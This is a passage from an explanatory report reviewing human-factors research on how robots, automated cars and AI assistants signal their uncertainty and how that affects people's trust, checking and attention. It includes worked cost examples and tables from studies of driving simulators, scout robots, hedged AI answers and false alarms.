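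The random reports are more worrying because participants tended to follow the vehicle's reports whether or not they were accurate. In the short run they had little choice, since they couldn't tell an inaccurate report from an accurate one until enough tasks had gone wrong.

### Confidence attached to a recommendation

In the driving studies, people could take over part of a task. When a robot gives advice, people have to accept or reject it, so researchers can test whether a signal helps them reject bad advice. The clearest example of a signal that helped comes from an online experiment by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*.

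Participants searched eight buildings in each of three simulated missions. A scout robot scanned each building first and reported whether it was safe. Participants could then put on protective gear, which took time, or go straight in. If they entered a dangerous building without gear, they died in the simulation and had to restart the mission. One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen, so about one in six of its recommendations was wrong.

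The robot gave its recommendation alone, or added either its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or a list of what its sensors had detected. The confidence figure was informative because the faulty camera sometimes disagreed with the working sensors, which lowered the figure on occasions when the robot was wrong. The table shows results for the faulty robot. The last two columns are rough estimates from the published averages, assuming that exactly a sixth of the recommendations in each group were wrong.

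| What the robot gave | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 52% | 72% | 22% | 57% |
| Recommendation and confidence | 97% | 92% | 4% | 28% |
| Recommendation and sensor reports | 94% | 87% | 9% | 34% |

Following the faulty robot every time would have been right in about 83 per cent of cases, but participants who received only its recommendations did worse. They knew, or came to suspect, that the robot made mistakes, but had no indication of which recommendations were wrong. They rejected many correct recommendations and still followed more than half of the wrong ones. Participants who also received a confidence level or a sensor report made fewer errors of both kinds. The share of recommendations they followed did not change significantly, so the benefit came from choosing better which ones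 to follow.

When the robot was always right, neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. People followed 93 per cent of its recommendations when it gave no explanation and 88 per cent when it gave a confidence level. The drop could be due to chance, but one would expect a drop if confidence levels below 100 per cent make people doubt correct advice.

Trust in the faulty robot rose from 4.31 to 6.15 on a seven-point scale when it reported its confidence, close to the 6.39 for the perfect robot with no explanation. As with the predictive gestures, people thought better of the robot even though it was wrong just as often. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot more because it had become more useful. They are less comfortable with the finding that people who saw only a percentage also felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage contains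 no information about that. These people could avoid the robot's mistakes, but only the group with sensor reports had any chance of working out that the camera needed repair.

A much earlier experiment found a similar benefit for experienced professionals. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network advised them on detecting and responding to ice on the aircraft, which can cause a stall, or loss of lift. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half received continually updated information about its confidence.

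Spain (2009) reports in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* that the first group had a fixed figure of 70 per cent, while the updated confidence moved between 89, 50 and 25 per cent. Like Robot A's owner, the first group had a sound average that was the same for every approach.

Pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, so the signal helped them after they had acted on advice as well as when they were deciding whether to accept it. A pilot who has acted on advice at 50 per cent confidence has a reason to watch what happens next and be ready to undo the action. Pilots who had only the overall figure tended to follow the system too often, according to Spain.

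Spain objects that following advice is different from trusting it, and measured both in an experiment. In it, 115 people looked for military targets in simulated radar images with help from an imperfect diagnostic aid, which had a confidence of 75, 50 or 25 per cent. People's trust in the aid and their willingness to follow it both varied with its confidence, particularly when the images were poor. But people were also more likely to report targets that weren't there as the aid's confidence rose.

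Low confidence caused a different problem, because a low number can have two meanings. If an aid puts the chance of a target at 25 per cent, there is a 75 per cent chance of no target, which is as useful to know as a 75 per cent chance of a target, whereas a figure of 50 per cent is uninformative. Spain concludes that participants instead treated low confidence as a sign of a poor aid, much as they might judge an adviser who sounded unsure, and so trusted it inappropriately. A kitchen robot would avoid some of this trouble if it reported "a one in four chance of dropping this glass" instead of "25 per cent confidence", which doesn't make clear what the number refers to.

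### When AI assistants hedge

The results for AI assistants are less encouraging. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared confident answers with answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, report that the hedges in that study made people less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them, but did not improve people's own accuracy. The hedges reduced reliance broadly and did not help people separate right answers from wrong ones.

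A general drop in reliance can be good or bad, depending on how much people relied on the assistant before. Suppose users accept 90 per cent of an assistant's answers and check the rest, and hedging lowers that to 70 per cent for right and wrong answers alike. They then make 20 more checks per hundred answers. Count each check as 1 unit of effort and each missed error as a loss of 10. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, the extra checks take 20 units and catch four errors, which saves 40. If only a twentieth are wrong, the same checks catch one error and save 10. In the first case, users should have been checking every answer, and a notice on the box would have worked as well as a hedge on each one.

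Poelitz and colleagues tested the effect of better-targeted hedges. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece for an AI system to find and place. Descriptions such as "the pink piece" often fit several pieces, and the person can't see which one the system has chosen. The 210 participants took that person's role and said, for one recorded move at a time, whether they would accept it, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The AI system was GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026, and it had chosen the right piece in only 36 per cent of the moves.

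| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The system's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

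With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description helped because people could compare it with their request. Hedging about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones helped further, and people then did about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers could place these hedges only because they knew which moves were wrong, so the result shows what a nearly ideal signal, which no robot has, could achieve with a human partner.

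The hedges that a real system could have produced helped far less. The researchers had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever the probability was spread over many pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69 per cent) were wrong, but 64 per cent of all moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. When a correct move was hedged, acceptance dropped from 87 to 49 per cent.

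Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Their results lean in that direction, but none of the differences between these hedges and the description alone was statistically significant. It is also unclear whether people took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56 to 62 per cent when the model's own uncertainty determined the hedging, but fell from 51 to 37 per cent when the researchers chose where to hedge. The safer conclusion is that a signal that barely distinguished right moves from wrong ones gave no measurable help. Participants also only said what they would do, and did not face the consequences of a wrongly placed piece.

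The model's uncertainty rose when instructions were vague, as it should. But when the researchers replayed the moves with several look-alike pieces on the table, errors increased from 19 to 50 per cent and the uncertainty hardly changed, because the model confidently chose the wrong look-alike. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had a similar problem. A person who had learned that the system signals uncertainty when an instruction is vague would get no warning when it confused look-alike pieces.

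People may also pay more attention to results than to stated confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), as summarized by Poelitz and colleagues, found that an AI system's observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether people accepted its predictions than its stated confidence did. This is reasonable when people can't tell whether the stated confidence is reliable, but one bad run could lead them to disregard a reliable signal.

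Whether people take notice of a warning can depend on its format. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to match customers' emails with prepared replies. An AI system ranked eight replies for each email and marked each reply with either a decimal score or a coloured traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the best reply was ranked second.

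In one of these two cases, the first two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both had a yellow light. Of the people who saw the lights, 45 of 51 chose correctly, compared with 35 of 53 who saw the numbers. The matching lights apparently prompted people to compare the replies, while the numbers still ranked one above the other. In the other case, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, and the second reply, which was correct, had a red light. People who saw the numbers did better here because the red light made a low score seem almost like a prohibition.

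Two emails are weak evidence for any rule about formats, especially since the groups also differed on an email that the system had ranked correctly. Every group saw a signal, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better than no signal. It does show how a designer's choice of cut-off can change a user's decision while the underlying estimate stays the same.

### When the person can do better

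A signal that separates a robot's successes from its failures doesn't improve results if the person can't do better than the robot in the cases it flags. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found this with AI advice. According to Poelitz and colleagues, people who saw a confidence score for each recommendation were more likely to accept those with high scores than those with low ones. But their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases that were difficult for the AI.

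The checking example assumed that a check always catches a failure, but it can also show how much skill a user needs. Robot B's 20 doubtful tasks contain eight failures, and checking them all costs 20 units. Each failure caught saves 10, so the user has to catch at least two to break even. A user who catches four lowers the total cost of the hundred tasks from 100 to 80, while a perfect checker lowers it to 40. These figures still assume that the user never "corrects" something that was going well. People with the faulty scout robot often did that when they had only its recommendation to go on.

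If the user does the doubtful tasks personally, the comparison is between two failure rates. Let the robot fail with probability p and the person with probability h. Taking over is worthwhile when:

10 × (p − h) > 1

For Robot B's doubtful tasks, p is 0.4, so the person must fail at those particular tasks less than 30 per cent of the time. The person's overall failure rate may be a poor guide, because an owner who drops one object in a hundred might drop wet crystal much more often.

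This helps explain why the results differ so much. In the building searches, people could respond to a doubtful recommendation by putting on protective gear, which worked every time and needed no skill at judging buildings. The customer-service workers could read the email themselves. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people had only their own judgement, which was wrong in the same cases as the system's.

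A robot's signal should be most useful where the robot and the person fail for different reasons. A depth camera may miss clear glass that the robot's owner can easily see, so a warning about clear glass gives the owner an easy task. A warning about a slippery glass may not, if the owner's grip is no better than the robot's. Makers could find out which warnings give people easy tasks by measuring how well people do on the tasks the robot flags, instead of relying on people's average performance.

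Where people do no better than the robot, they may still be able to make a failure less likely or less serious. The operators of the simulated vehicle could abort and lose three points instead of five. An owner who is no better than the robot at carrying a wet glass safely can dry the glass first.

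## How uncertainty signals change where people look

People usually leave a task to a robot so that they can do something else, but they still have to decide how often to look up at it. Looking too often uses up the time the robot was supposed to save. If they look too rarely, a failure can get worse before they notice it.

### How often to look

Suppose a robot washes dishes while its owner works at a desk across the room. Sometimes it leaves the tap running into a blocked sink, and water spreads over the floor until the owner notices. Let c be the loss from each glance at the robot, r the number of failures per minute, and L the loss for each minute a failure goes unnoticed.

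If the owner looks up every T minutes, glances cost c/T per minute. A failure is equally likely to begin at any moment between two glances, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average and costs LT/2. With r failures per minute:

average cost per minute = c/T + rLT/2

Frequent glances make the first part large, and rare glances make the second part large. The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives the best interval:

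T = √(2c ÷ (rL))

Suppose a glance interrupts the owner for six seconds, so c is 0.1 minutes, and each minute of unnoticed flooding adds 2.5 minutes of mopping. With plates, the robot fails once in 50 minutes, so r is 0.02 and the owner should look up every two minutes. With pans, it fails four times as often, and the best interval halves to one minute.

An owner who can't see from the desk what the robot is washing has to check plates and pans at the same interval. If pans take up half the washing time, the best compromise is to check about every 76 seconds, which is too often for plates and too seldom for pans.

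| What the owner knows | Interval with plates | Interval with pans | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot is washing | 120 s | 60 s | 9.0 minutes |
| Only the average failure rate | 76 s | 76 s | 9.5 minutes |

Knowing about the pans saves only half a minute an hour, surprisingly little for a fourfold difference in risk. The saving is much larger when failures are concentrated in a short part of the job. If the same number of failures all happened during one tenth of the washing time, an owner who knew which tenth would look every 24 seconds during it and not at all otherwise, and the time lost would fall from 9.5 minutes an hour to 3. In general, if all the failures fall within a share f of the time, knowing when to look multiplies the time lost by √f.

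These savings assume that the owner learns about the risk without having to look, for example from a chime. A light on the robot would require the owner to look up, and the owner could check the sink in the same glance.

The formula also assumes that damage builds up steadily and that a user who glances over will always see it. These assumptions are roughly true of a flooded kitchen but not of a car, where nearly all the damage happens in one moment.

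### Steady performance and inattention

In human factors research, complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, usually because other tasks compete for attention. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed.

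The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between the low and high levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation alternated. In a version where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

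People did worse with the constant automation, but it was predictable only in its average success rate. They still couldn't tell which malfunction it would miss next, just as the owner of Robot A can't tell which task it will fail when it reports 90 per cent confidence before every one. A steady average gives people no reason to check at one moment rather than another, and once they know it roughly, they learn little from further checks. When the success rate keeps changing, each check also helps them keep their estimate up to date. A signal that shows when failure is likely gives people a better reason to check, because they can also use it to decide when to look.

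A designer could instead try to keep people alert by letting the system fail more. In one experiment from the doctoral dissertation *"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023), 119 people made decisions with simulated robots. Rodriguez concludes that lower reliability can help people calibrate their trust, because they see several errors and learn to recognise them. In two larger studies of recommendation software, lower reliability also reduced the overtrust that explanations and user controls could produce.

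People may well learn from extra failures, but they also have to deal with the consequences. In the washing-up example, making the robot fail four times as often would get the owner to look twice as often, but it would also double the total cost, even if the owner chose the best interval each time. This might be worthwhile in training, where failures do little harm. In ordinary use, improving people's attention without making the robot worse would be better.

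### Telling people where the failures are

The simplest way to communicate uncertainty is to explain when the system tends to fail. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, told operators how the automation's reliability depended on context. The operators then detected significantly more automation failures in situations where people were known to do badly.

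Bagheri and Jamieson compared their participants with people from earlier experiments who had received no such information, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the result. The result is still encouraging because the remedy takes so little effort. An owner who knows that the robot floods the kitchen when it washes pans doesn't need a display if the owner can tell when the robot has reached the pans.

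It is hard to say whether someone who misses a failure was complacent. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that calling operators complacent blames them for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). They also pointed out that people who divide their attention as well as possible will still miss some failures.

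In the washing-up example, suppose some faults do no harm if the owner steps in within 30 seconds. An owner who looks up every two minutes will catch only a quarter of them in time, even if that interval is well chosen. The best interval gets longer as the robot improves. If the failure rate falls to a hundredth, the owner should look a tenth as often, and each remaining failure will go unnoticed for ten times as long.

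To show that people are complacent, researchers need to know how often people looked at the automation and how often they should have. The 1993 experiment found that people using automation of constant reliability missed more failures. They performed well when they had nothing else to do, so they were able to see the failures, but this doesn't show that they were wrong to spend time on steering and fuel, which were also part of the job.

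### A heartbeat on the dashboard

Drivers of automated cars make the same trade-off with much more at stake. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself and the person may do something else, but must take over when the car signals. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) tested whether displaying the car's uncertainty would help people decide when to look at the road.

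Each of the 34 participants took a 20-minute motorway trip at 70 miles an hour in a driving simulator. While the car drove, they did a visual search task on a tablet fixed to the centre console. The fog changed between four levels, with visibility from about 1,000 metres down to 90. The researchers chose fog because it interferes with the laser sensors that some automated cars use, and because people new to automated driving would understand why it made the car uncertain.

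Half the participants had a dashboard display showing an animated heartbeat with a number beside it. The heart rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear weather to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen turned red for half a second at each increase. The other half had no uncertainty display.

The car failed only once, near the end of the trip and in thick fog. It was approaching a stopped vehicle while another car passed on the right, and it prompted the driver to take over with seven seconds left before a collision. The driver had to notice both vehicles and decide how to avoid them.

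| | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time until the driver first steered, braked or accelerated | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Correct answers about the driving situation, midway through the trip | 68% | 49% |
| Effort, on a seven-point scale | 5.5 | 3.7 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in time to the driver's first action. Drivers with the display did not clearly react sooner, but they kept a larger safety margin and swerved less sharply, probably because they had already been watching the road and knew where the other cars were. The answers about the driving situation support this explanation, but less firmly than the published p-value of 0.037 suggests. The test treated each person's four answers as if they came from four different people,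 which makes the p-value too low.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. Kunze and colleagues compared the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the fog was thickest, with the 40 seconds before that, when the weather was clear. Drivers without the display looked at the road and instruments about as often in fog as in clear weather. The researchers used their model to estimate that drivers with the display made about ten more monitoring glances a minute than drivers without it in clear weather, and about 23 more in fog. Some of these extra glances went to the display itself. But the share of time these drivers spent looking at the road also rose by 22 percentage points in fog, and the share they spent looking at the search task fell by the same amount.

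Trust followed a similar pattern. Drivers' trust rose by about 16 points on a percentage scale for each step towards clear weather when they had the display, but hardly changed when they didn't. In Lee and See's terms, the display improved the resolution of trust, because trust changed with the car's capability.

The drivers without the display could see the same fog through the windscreen. They may have been too busy with the search task to notice it, or they may not have realised that fog affects a car's sensors. If they didn't realise this, one sentence of explanation before the trip might have had much of the same effect as the heartbeat display. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the display both drew attention to the fog and showed that it mattered. Adding a group that learned about fog and sensors beforehand but had no display would have shown which explanation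 was right.

### What the display cost

Drivers with the heartbeat display solved fewer search tasks than drivers without it, even in clear weather, when it indicated the lowest uncertainty. They spent about 12 per cent of their viewing time on the display before the takeover request. They also reported much more effort, and particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. The health bar similarly made operators of a mobile robot worse at their second task.

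The light on the washing-up robot has the same problem. A driver who looks up from a tablet to read the dashboard has already made much of the effort needed to look at the road. The red flash was meant to attract attention when the risk rose, but the drivers apparently didn't rely on it. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can see from the corner of the eye. Vibration is another way to alert someone who is looking elsewhere.

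People may also stop checking an uncertainty display, just as they stop checking the car, when the car keeps driving safely. Kunze and colleagues cite a study by Large, Burnett and colleagues (2017) in which people who had monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep monitoring the display if the car went on driving safely, but one 20-minute trip is too short to test this.

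The display did not make drivers more frustrated, and their own heart rates did not follow the one on the screen. A racing heartbeat on a dashboard might have alarmed people, so the finding is useful to designers who worry about admitting that a system is fallible.

These results have two other limits. All the drivers went through the fog levels in the same order, with the worst conditions at or near the end, so their responses to fog may partly reflect how long they had been in the car. The researchers accepted this because they wanted the failure to come when people were most likely to be complacent. Each driver also experienced only one failure, when the heartbeat was fastest, so the experiment can't show how people would respond after many foggy trips without a failure.

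### Looking up more or looking away more

Two earlier driving studies also found that uncertainty displays made takeovers safer or faster, but the displays affected attention differently in each. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers a schematic uncertain face on the dashboard when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, drivers who had been shown the face had more time left before a collision. They also appeared more aware of their surroundings and seemed to know more about the system's fallibility, and they trusted the system more.

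Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show how well the car could cope. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer and spent more time on other tasks than drivers without them, but took over faster when they had to. By contrast, users of the heartbeat display did less of their other task and looked at the road more in fog, but did not take over significantly faster.

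Both changes could be improvements. Someone who watches the road constantly can use a signal to learn when it is safe to look away, and someone absorbed in a tablet can use it to learn when to look up. The participants in the two experiments may have started from different habits. Kunze and colleagues add that the search task may have kept all their drivers alert enough to react quickly, so the display could do little to speed them up.

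Total time spent looking at the road is therefore as poor a measure of a signal's value as total minutes of manual driving. In the washing-up example, the owner who knows what the robot is washing looks up 45 times an hour on average, compared with 47 for the owner who doesn't, so nearly all the benefit comes from when the owner looks.

### Looking at the warning instead of the road

A signal can also draw people's eyes to the wrong place. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, studied partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise it constantly. Drivers aged 39 to 65 drove a simulator in three sessions over three weeks. Each test drive had 20 events, involving bends, traffic jams, fog or missing road markings. Sixteen events caused no trouble, and in the other four, part or all of the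 automation stopped working.

One group had an ordinary dashboard. The other group's dashboard also showed a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as the automation approached its limits, with an icon and a short text giving the cause and what to do. When control returned to the driver, this group also heard falling notes and felt jerks in the steering wheel.

Drivers with the extra signals looked at the dashboard much more than the other group before bends where the automated steering was about to stop. The published table gives 42 and 50 per cent of their viewing time in the first and last drives, compared with 9 and 8 per cent for the other group. The paper's text gives much lower averages for the same comparison, 10 and 2 per cent, so the size of the effect is unclear. The increase was smaller before missing road markings, and there was no significant difference in traffic jams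 or fog.

Monsaingeon and colleagues interpret the extra looks as a more appropriate level of attention, which is debatable for a driver who is about to have to steer round a bend. The extra signals did not significantly improve lane keeping in bends or where markings were missing. In the first drive, people with the signals averaged 1.12 metres from the lane centre after the steering stopped in a bend, compared with 0.81 metres for the others, but the effect of the signals was not significant.

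Driving improved only in fog, where people with the extra signals stayed about 0.3 metres from the lane centre and the others about 0.43. The people with the signals didn't look at the dashboard any more than the others did. The experiment can't show which signal helped, because one group received all of them and the other received none. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers noticed the coloured cloud from the corner of their eye in fog, but took time to read the icon and text before bends. This is plausible, since the message stayed up for 20 seconds before a bend and only three in fog, but the notes and the steering wheel could explain the result just as well.

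Drivers with the extra signals knew more about the automation's limits in bends and traffic jams, and their trust rose more over the three weeks. They also rated their workload higher, at 21.6 out of 60 compared with 16.2, though workload fell with practice in both groups. Better knowledge did not lead to better driving in bends, where even a driver who fully understands the limits can still be reading the signals when the steering stops.

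Other designers have tried moving the signal closer to where people need to look. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) evaluates three ways to guide drivers' gaze back to the road while they do another task on a head-up display, which projects images into their forward view. In *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018) mounted a strip of 30 lights directly above the tablet people used for another task, so that they could see the car's reported reliability without looking up. The strip changed from green to red as reported reliability fell.

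All 20 participants in that study thought automated cars should communicate their reliability, and 70 per cent wanted this in risky situations. But the researchers collected opinions and did not report where people looked. They also set the colour of the lights for long stretches without regard to the car's performance, which stayed at 70 per cent. The study gives some idea of what drivers would like, but little evidence about whether the lights would help them look up at the right time.

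A light strip beside the tablet makes the warning easy to notice, while a head-up display keeps the driver's eyes near the road. A driver who sees the strip's red lights still has to look up and work out what is happening, so the lights would have to come on early enough to leave time for that.

### Looking after something has gone wrong

People also adjust their attention without a display, based on how they see the system behave. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people sat in a driving simulator and watched online videos while a car with conditional automation drove them along a motorway. The first of three 15-minute drives was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes drifted slightly towards the lane markings, and participants believed that half their payment depended on how well the drive went.

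They watched the video for 42 per cent of the time in the first drive and 27 per cent in the second. They also took manual control more often, an average of 3.3 times compared with 1.3, and reported less trust.

These drivers responded to the greater risk by looking up, whereas the drivers without a heartbeat display hardly responded to fog. The drifting may explain the difference, because people can see a car drift towards the next lane but can't see that its sensors are working poorly. The payment may also have mattered, but Ebinger and colleagues changed it together with the weather and the car's behaviour, so we can't tell how much each contributed. If drifting was the main cause, uncertainty signals should help most where people can't otherwise see signs of the risk.

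In the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. Half the participants experienced this early in the drive and half late. Trust fell by about a third in both groups, with no significant difference between them. This adds to the mixed evidence on when failures harm trust most.

Ebinger and colleagues followed the early group for the rest of the drive. Monitoring rose significantly when the car failed and fell again when the car recovered, ending at about its starting level. Trust took longer to return, but it also recovered fully.

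The researchers see this as evidence that drivers adjust well to the automation's behaviour, and they worry that people lose some of its benefits while their trust recovers. One could equally worry that people relaxed too soon. Both lane departures came within the first ten kilometres of a 33-kilometre drive, and participants had no information about the system's limits. After two unexplained departures, drivers had good reason to think a third was more likely than they had believed at the outset, so they should have kept looking up somewhat more often than at the start. They may have done so, but by an amount too small to detect with only 19 people in the monitoring analysis.

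Drivers who pay more attention only after the car swerves are too late to respond to that swerve. The extra attention may help with the next failure if failures come in clusters, but if each failure is independent of the last, attention is no more useful then than at any other time. An uncertainty signal can improve the timing only if it appears before the failure and leaves drivers enough time to act.

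### What people stop looking at

When a signal draws attention to one place, people have less attention for everything else. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air traffic control experiment in which people used two kinds of automation. The simpler kind highlighted aircraft that might be on conflicting paths. When the more advanced kind failed, the highlighting could help people notice if it was working. If the highlighting also failed, people were worse at detecting the failure, which suggests that they had relied too heavily on it to tell them where to look.

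An owner could make the same mistake with Robot B, although its confidence reports are accurate. It fails four times as often as its average on tasks it reports doubt about, and a quarter as often on the rest. If its tasks take equally long and its failures do equal damage, it is best to glance at the robot twice as often during doubtful tasks as one would without the signal, and half as often during the others. An owner who looks up only when the robot reports doubt will therefore look too seldom, and will be slow to notice the two of its ten failures that happen during the other tasks.

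## When the signal is wrong, ignored or too costly to follow

Robots A and B both fail once in ten tasks. A robot that fails once in a hundred would be much better to own, but its owner would find its warnings harder to believe.

### Warnings about rare failures

Suppose such a robot handles 1,000 objects and drops ten. It has a good failure detector, which warns the owner before nine of the ten drops and wrongly flags only 10 per cent of the 990 successes. That still produces 99 false alarms, so only nine of the 108 warnings (8 per cent) come before a drop. Of the 892 objects handled without a warning, the robot drops one, or about 0.1 per cent.

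The owner still learns something in both cases. Without a detector, the chance of a drop would be 1 per cent every time. With one, it is about eight times higher after a warning and nine times lower when there is no warning. Whether 8 per cent is high enough to act on depends on how much time the owner loses when the robot drops something. The table shows how many minutes the owner loses per 1,000 objects if carrying an object takes one minute.

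| Time to deal with a drop | Ignore every warning | Carry every flagged object |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 200 | 128 |
| 6 minutes | 60 | 114 |

If a drop takes twenty minutes to deal with, the owner should carry every flagged object, even though eleven warnings in twelve are false. If it takes six minutes, following the warnings takes nearly twice as long as ignoring them, so an owner who ignores them is using the robot well.

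Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe what people can learn from an alarm system with two numbers:

positive predictive value = correct warnings ÷ all warnings

negative predictive value = correct silences ÷ all silences

In this example, 8 per cent of warnings are right, and the robot holds on to 99.9 per cent of the objects it gives no warning about. Both figures depend on how often the robot fails as well as on the detector. If an update cut the drops from ten in 1,000 objects to one and left the detector unchanged, fewer than one warning in a hundred would be right. A robot that fails less often therefore needs a better detector to keep the same share of its warnings right. At the original drop rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent for half the warnings to be right.

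### False alarms and missed failures

People can respond to a warning system by acting when it gives a warning and by relaxing when it doesn't. Meyer (2004) called these responses "compliance" and "reliance", using "reliance" in a narrower sense than Lee and See do. On Meyer's account, false alarms should mainly weaken compliance, and missed failures should mainly weaken reliance. An owner who has had many false alarms from a robot has reason to doubt its next warning, but no reason to worry more when it gives none. If the robot has dropped glasses without warning, the owner should watch it more when it gives no warning, but should still act on its warnings.

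Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this separation with 32 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The last two alarms were each right in 60 per cent of trials.

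As Meyer's account predicts, people whose alarm often missed failures still responded to it about as fast as people with the perfect alarm (0.37 versus 0.41 seconds), but they followed the target less accurately, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge.

False alarms harmed performance more than the account predicts. People in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond after a correct alarm, compared with 0.91 seconds for people with no alarm. They were also worse at following the target before any alarm had sounded, even though their alarm never missed a failure and they could in theory have ignored the gauge until they heard it.

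Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they reduce trust in the whole system. They also consider whether people looked at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alarm faster, but doubt this because responses were slow. Looking early still seems reasonable in this experiment, because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and twelve seconds after the start, and was wrong nearly half the time. Silence was therefore mostly a short wait for an alarm that people would have to check. Quiet periods would be much longer with a kitchen robot that warned about one object in nine.

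Other evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reports an eye-tracking experiment in which frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the instruments and away from their other tasks. But Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. In three of their groups, 50 to 90 per cent of alarms were false, yet everyone relaxed when the system was silent. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, reports a baggage-screening experiment in which false alarms did no more harm than misses. The claim that missed failures affect how much users relax is the better supported of the two. But makers shouldn't assume that any number of false alarms is acceptable as long as a detector never misses a failure.

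### Crying wolf

People who hear many false alarms often respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues studied it in four experiments with 256 people, who ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm marked containers that might be faulty, and participants had five seconds to decide whether to send each one for rework. The alarm flagged 80 per cent of faulty containers and 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers changed only how many containers were faulty, so that the share of correct alarms ranged from 10 to 90 per cent.

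In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct. When 10 per cent of alarms were correct, participants eventually acted on only about 16 per cent of all alarms. When 70 per cent or more were correct, they acted on nearly all. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were correct at most half the time, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on virtually every alarm.

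The people who ignored the alarms were mostly right to do so, because participants lost the same two points for reworking a good container as for passing a faulty one. Acting on only some of the alarms was a worse strategy. When 30 per cent of alarms were correct, the people who did this acted on 47 per cent of them. They could not tell which alarms were correct, so they could expect to be right about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if they had ignored them all. In a real plant, a missed fault may be far worse than an unnecessary repair, so ignoring alarms could be disastrous.

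In the second experiment, people could check the container before deciding. The check took about eight seconds and was always accurate. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, and people checked most alarms even when only 10 per cent were correct. Lengthening the check to 14 seconds changed little, but adding a third task brought part of the effect back. In the experiment with the third task, people ignored most alarms when only 10 per cent were correct, but still checked most of them when 30 per cent were.

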